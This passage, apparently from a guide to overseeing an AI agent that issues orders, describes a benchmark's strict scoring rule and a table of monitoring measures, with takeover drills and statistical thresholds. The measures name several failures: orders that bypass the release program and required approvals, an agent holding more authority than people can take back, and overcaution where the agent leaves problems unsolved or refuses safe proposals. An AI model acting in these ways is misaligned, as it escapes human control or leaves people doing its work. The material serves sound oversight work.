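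### A scorecard for the whole arrangement

A scorecard should not let good results offset unsafe ones. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergencies, counts an exercise as a success only if the agent achieves every goal without ever breaking a safety constraint, even if it later recovers. An agent that completes 90 of 100 exercises but breaks a safety constraint in 8 of those 90 would score 82. The benchmark separately reports exercises that were safe but incomplete, which helps to distinguish a reckless agent from one that does too little.

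The organisation can collect these measures monthly for each instruction type:

| Measure | Bad reading | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals per 10,000 | A sustained rise | The agent or its working conditions have changed |
| Instructions that are safe only if another follows | More than in the qualifying tests | A failure of the agent would put the system at risk |
| Problems the agent leaves unsolved | A rise without more unsafe proposals | The agent has become too cautious, and people are doing its work |
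| Planted faults missed by both the check and the approver | More than the safety case assumes | The two share a weakness |
| Safe proposals refused | A sustained rise | The check's data or limits need attention |
| Questions and refusals from recipients | A fall to zero | Recipients may have stopped checking |
| Orders without a required approval | Any | An order has bypassed the release program, or the program is faulty. Stop the agent |
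| Slowest takeover in a drill | Longer than the time budget | The agent has more authority than people can safely take back |
| Hours within tested conditions | Below 95 per cent | Much of the work lies outside the evidence |

Small counts vary by chance. If recipients refuse two orders in an average month, they will refuse five or more in about one month in 19 even if nothing has changed. The organisation should investigate such a month but wait for a second one before concluding that the agent has got worse. But it must reduce the agent's authority after a single unapproved order or failed takeover drill.
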